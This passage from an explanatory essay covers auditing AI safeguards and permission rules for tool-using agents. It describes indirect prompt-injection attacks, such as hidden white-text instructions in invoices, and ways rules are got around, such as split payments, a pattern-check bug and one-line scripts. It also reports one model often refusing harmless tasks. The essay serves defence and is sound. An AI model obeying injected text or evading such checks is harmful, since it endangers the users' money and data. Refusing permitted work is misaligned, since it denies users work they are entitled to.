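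An auditor could measure how well the policy predicts the classifier's behaviour. Suppose two experts, working only from the policy, each decide whether it forbids each of 200 borderline requests. They agree on 150, and the classifier matches them on 141 of those (94%). The auditor can investigate the other nine as possible departures from the policy. On the 50 requests where the experts disagree, the policy is unclear, so the classifier's answers in effect become the policy. The company should clarify the text and retrain the classifier, or at least decide which answers it wants.

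Reading the policy therefore only partly lets an auditor predict what the safeguard will do with a given input. A regulator could still reasonably require a policy, since it adds little burden and gives an auditor something to test against. The case for also requiring a list of forbidden words is much weaker. Chen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding one, and it would block many people with innocent questions about biology.

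Other parts of the system are written rules, which an auditor can check completely. They include the threshold, the instruction to stop after a flag, and any conditions that exempt a user or product from screening. For example, a company might switch off the biology classifier for vetted vaccine researchers. An auditor should get the full list of exemptions, then compare the number of exchanges the model handled with the number the classifiers scored. A similar comparison would have exposed the gap at TD Bank.

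## Permission rules for AI agents: fixed limits around a learned system

A misuse classifier checks what people ask a model and what it answers. An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools it can call to send an email, read a file or make a payment, so it can also do harm through its actions. The model reads the user's request, proposes a tool call such as "pay $1,200 to this account", reads the result and proposes the next call.

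The user's request and the results of tool calls both reach the model as text, so an attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. For example, an invoice might contain an order to send the money to a different account, written in white letters on a white background.

A learned classifier can estimate whether an invoice contains an instruction aimed at the model. A permission rule is ordinary code that checks the tool call rather than the invoice, after the model proposes the call and before it runs. Because the rule only compares an account number with a list, it doesn't have to handle every way of wording an attack, as the classifier does.

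*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested three such classifiers on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with hostile instructions hidden in the material the agent reads. The classifiers often missed attacks and often flagged harmless text. Such classifiers can do well on other tests. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested two small open models with a detector and special marks around untrusted text. The smaller model still obeyed the attacker in 12% of attacks, and the larger in none. Rules limiting each agent to its task let through 1.3% of attacks on the smaller model and 7.7% on the larger, so the detector and marks worked better on the larger model. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and the paper cites other research in which attackers who adapted got past 12 recent defences, most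 of them more than 90% of the time.

### Paying invoices under three rules

Suppose a building firm lets an agent read its invoice inbox and pay the bills. Software between the agent and the bank allows payments only to accounts on a list of approved payees. It makes payments of up to $5,000 automatically and holds larger ones until a person approves them. The only other tool call it allows is reading the inbox, so the agent can't change the list.

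| What the agent proposes | What the software does |
|---|---|
| $1,200 to an approved plumber | Pays |
| $1,200 to an account named in hidden text | Blocks it |
| $7,000 to an approved timber merchant | Waits for a person |
| Five payments of $4,900 to the timber merchant in one day | Pays all five |
| $4,800 to the plumber for work nobody did | Pays |
| An email sending the payroll file to a stranger | Blocks it |

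The five payments get around the limit in the same way as splitting a cash deposit. The firm can prevent this by applying the $5,000 limit to each payee's total for the day. With 40 approved payees, the agent could still pay out $200,000 a day without asking anyone, so the firm might also cap the daily total across all payees at $20,000.

An auditor can use a solver to prove that the payment cap holds, as with a limit on share orders, provided every payment passes through the software. The cap holds even if an attacker controls the model completely, because the rules don't take the hidden instructions as input. If a classifier misses one hostile invoice in 1,000, that invoice could be for any amount.

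To check whether the software followed the rules in practice, the auditor can replay each proposed call in the log and compare the result with the logged decision. The auditor can then check the log against the bank statement. A payment that appears only on the statement bypassed the software. Many organisations would struggle with this check. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, but only 49% can audit every action their agents take.

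Neither the proof nor the log shows whether the plumber did the work, so a dishonest supplier on the list can send false invoices for amounts below the limit. A criminal who takes over the plumber's email account can send them too, but the money still goes to the plumber unless the criminal persuades someone at the firm to change the account number on the list. The auditor should ask who can edit the list and how they confirm a change.

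Aljumaily and colleagues also found that a fully compromised model, simulated behind their strictest rules, could still write a false report in a permitted place or put a malicious link in a permitted email. Stricter checks on the details of each call would not have helped. The building firm could compare invoices with its purchase orders, or train a classifier to spot unusual invoices. The classifier would look for harm that the rules allow, and the cap would limit the damage from anything it missed.

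### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, limits what hostile text can influence inside the agent. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. When a user asks the agent to pay new invoices, a planning model sees the request but not the invoices, and writes a short program to open each invoice, find the account and the amount, and pay. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoices and fills in those values. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with where it came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against written rules.

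A hidden instruction to email the payroll file can't add a step, because the program is already written. Hidden text could still trick the second model into reporting the wrong account number, which is why the labels matter. One rule in *CaMeLoT* forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted data. That would block a payment to the wrong account, but also every honest payment, because the amount comes from the invoice. The firm could write an exception for amounts that the program looks up in its own purchase orders, using the invoice only to find the order number. A person would have to handle bills without a purchase order, such as electricity.

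CaMeL checks its rules as the program runs. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program runs. This check can prove, for example, that every path through the program includes a request for approval before a certain action. If a path doesn't, the check identifies it and the planning model can try to repair the program. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

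An attacker can still use text to choose between steps already in the program. If the program pays invoices marked "urgent" today and the rest on Friday, the sender decides when an invoice is paid.

### How many tasks still work

According to Aljumaily and colleagues, CaMeL originally completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. In a newer test, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found larger losses in a harder setting. For *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, they rebuilt AgentDojo so that a lead agent delegates work to specialist agents. They tested CaMeL on each agent separately, and then an extended version that also protects the messages between agents.

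| Model | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Separate CaMeL | Extended CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, no CaMeL | Separate CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

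Fable 5's figures are low partly because it often refused harmless tasks. Of the 45 tasks with no refusals, it completed 91.1% without protection and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

The few attacks that succeeded against separate CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents. In one task, the lead agent copied text from a website into its instructions to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated those instructions as trusted, so it obeyed a command hidden in that text and sent a malicious link. Every agent had followed its own rules. The extended version sends untrusted text through a separate channel that the planning model can't see, and none of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded.

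This is stronger evidence than a clean test alone, because the design explains why the attacks failed. But the current software may not fully follow the design. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that it can leave a value labelled as trusted even though untrusted data helped determine it.

On this benchmark, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL lowered its task completion rate by 13 to 21 percentage points with no measurable gain in security. This result would be a poor reason to remove CaMeL, because participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every frontier model tested.

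Most failed tasks needed a step that became apparent only after the agent had read something. For example, if an invoice refers to a delivery charge in an attached letter, a program written in advance may have no instruction to open the letter.

These tests didn't use CaMeL's rules about data, which reduce task completion further. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with four recent models. It completed 13 to 17 tasks with the data rules off and only 4 to 6 with them on. Their own system, ELBA, completed 8 to 10 with its rules on. The effect of security rules on task completion evidently depends a great deal on which rules someone writes.

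All four models resisted the standard attacks even without rules. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a worst case for ELBA, in which any part of the agent that read a hostile instruction had to obey it. Between 16% and 42% of attacks succeeded without the rules, depending on the model, and none did with them. The rules also reduced the share of tasks ELBA completed under these attacks, from 67% to 76% without them to 40% to 48% with them.

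### When a model writes the rules

Progent leaves the agent as it is and checks each tool call against rules about the tool and its inputs. The building firm could write a rule that allows a payment if the account is on the list and the amount is at most $5,000. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it. With GPT-4o, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and Shi and colleagues report that the agent still completed about as many tasks. On another benchmark, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

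An office assistant may get thousands of different requests, and nobody can write suitable rules for each by hand. *Progent* therefore has a language model write them from the user's request, before the agent reads anything untrusted. The model can propose changes later, when the agent gets new information. A solver checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones didn't. If not, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval, as 6% of changes did on AgentDojo.

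The solver can show that a change gives the agent more power, but it can't determine whether the agent needs it. In the test that produced the 1.0% figure, the software approved every expansion automatically. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises hand-written rules because people make mistakes, and rules updated by a model because the model relies on its prompt to resist manipulation. The paper recommends using a separate model, isolated from the agent, to evaluate the updates.

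An auditor can read any set of model-written rules, but each task gets a new set, so nobody can review them all in advance. *Progent* also allows permanent rules, and the model can't override what they forbid. The building firm could put the payee list and the payment cap in the permanent rules. An auditor could prove once that those limits hold, and sample the model-written rules to see how often they allow more than the task needs.

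*NOMOS* (2026) turns an organisation's written policies into checks on tool calls. In its AgentDojo test, these checks cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 46.5% to zero, but completion of ordinary tasks fell by 8.3 percentage points. Removing the tools that a task didn't seem to need still let 11.8% of attacks succeed and reduced task completion by 20.8 points. Repeating the user's request to the model barely reduced task completion, but 31.9% of attacks still succeeded. The results for NOMOS, Progent and CaMeL come from different tests, so they don't show which system is best.

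### Rules about wording and rules about effects

A rule can look sensible and still be easy to get around. Aljumaily and colleagues took 33 attacks that had worked and checked how many each kind of rule would allow. A list of permitted tools allowed 27, simple checks on the inputs allowed 18, more careful checks allowed 6, and rules tied to the particular task allowed 1. A simple check might accept any email address ending in "acme.com", which includes addresses at "notacme.com". This flaw is easy to miss when reading the rule, so an auditor has to test it with such inputs.

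Deployed products have had this problem too. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks commands against written patterns before running them and may ask the user for approval. Zhou and colleagues report that in March 2026 a bug made it check only the first of several joined commands against the list of forbidden ones. Even without the bug, a rule that forbids the usual command for opening a file won't stop a one-line Python program that opens the same file. Operating system limits on which files the agent can reach are more reliable because they apply whatever command the agent uses. Payments are easier to control than computer commands because the software can check the account and the amount directly.

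*LivePI* (2026) describes fixed rules that depend on a detector's results as well as on the tool and its inputs. If the detector is learned, such a rule is no more predictable than the bank's cut-off at 0.8.

### Approvals granted by habit

Human approval helps only if people look at what they approve. Claude Code sometimes asks users to approve long strings of commands that few would read closely, and Citigroup's trader dismissed hundreds of warnings at once.

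Even a careful reviewer can lose to persistence. Suppose the reviewer catches 90% of bad requests, and a compromised agent makes 20. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one request gets through is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

If the software refuses everything after the third request in a task, the chance falls to about 27%. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated this problem and found that human review without rules failed against a compromised model in every case. Even when they assumed that the reviewer never tired, a severe action got through 92.6% of the time. When strict rules screened actions first, review cut the share of successful attacks from 23.1% to 8.7%, but it required more than one approval request for every two ordinary tasks. These figures depend on assumptions about reviewers that nobody has measured.

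The building firm could make approvals more meaningful by choosing a limit that few legitimate invoices exceed. The approval screen should also show the account and amount that the software will send to the bank, rather than the agent's own description of the payment, which a malicious invoice may have influenced.

### Official advice

On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, published guidance on AI agents with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance lists the risk of privilege escalation, in which a system gains more access than it should have. *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), a secondary summary, says organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk tasks. TechInformed,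 a technology news site, reports that operators should also tie each agent's identity to authorised roles and refuse access to any agent not on a trusted register.

The US standards agency, NIST, is at an earlier stage. It asked for public comments on security guidelines for agents, and the Future of Life Institute (2026), a research and policy organisation, was among those that replied. In October NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a blog series on how agents identify themselves and what they are authorised to do.

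Neither the joint guidance nor a blog post is binding, and US guidance on bank models doesn't cover agents. Where the law requires hard limits, it is usually because of what the agent does. For example, an agent that sends share orders in the EU has to stay within the same kind of limits as any other trading software. A sensible payment cap for a building firm can't come from general advice on agents, so the firm has to choose its own, as brokers do with their order limits.
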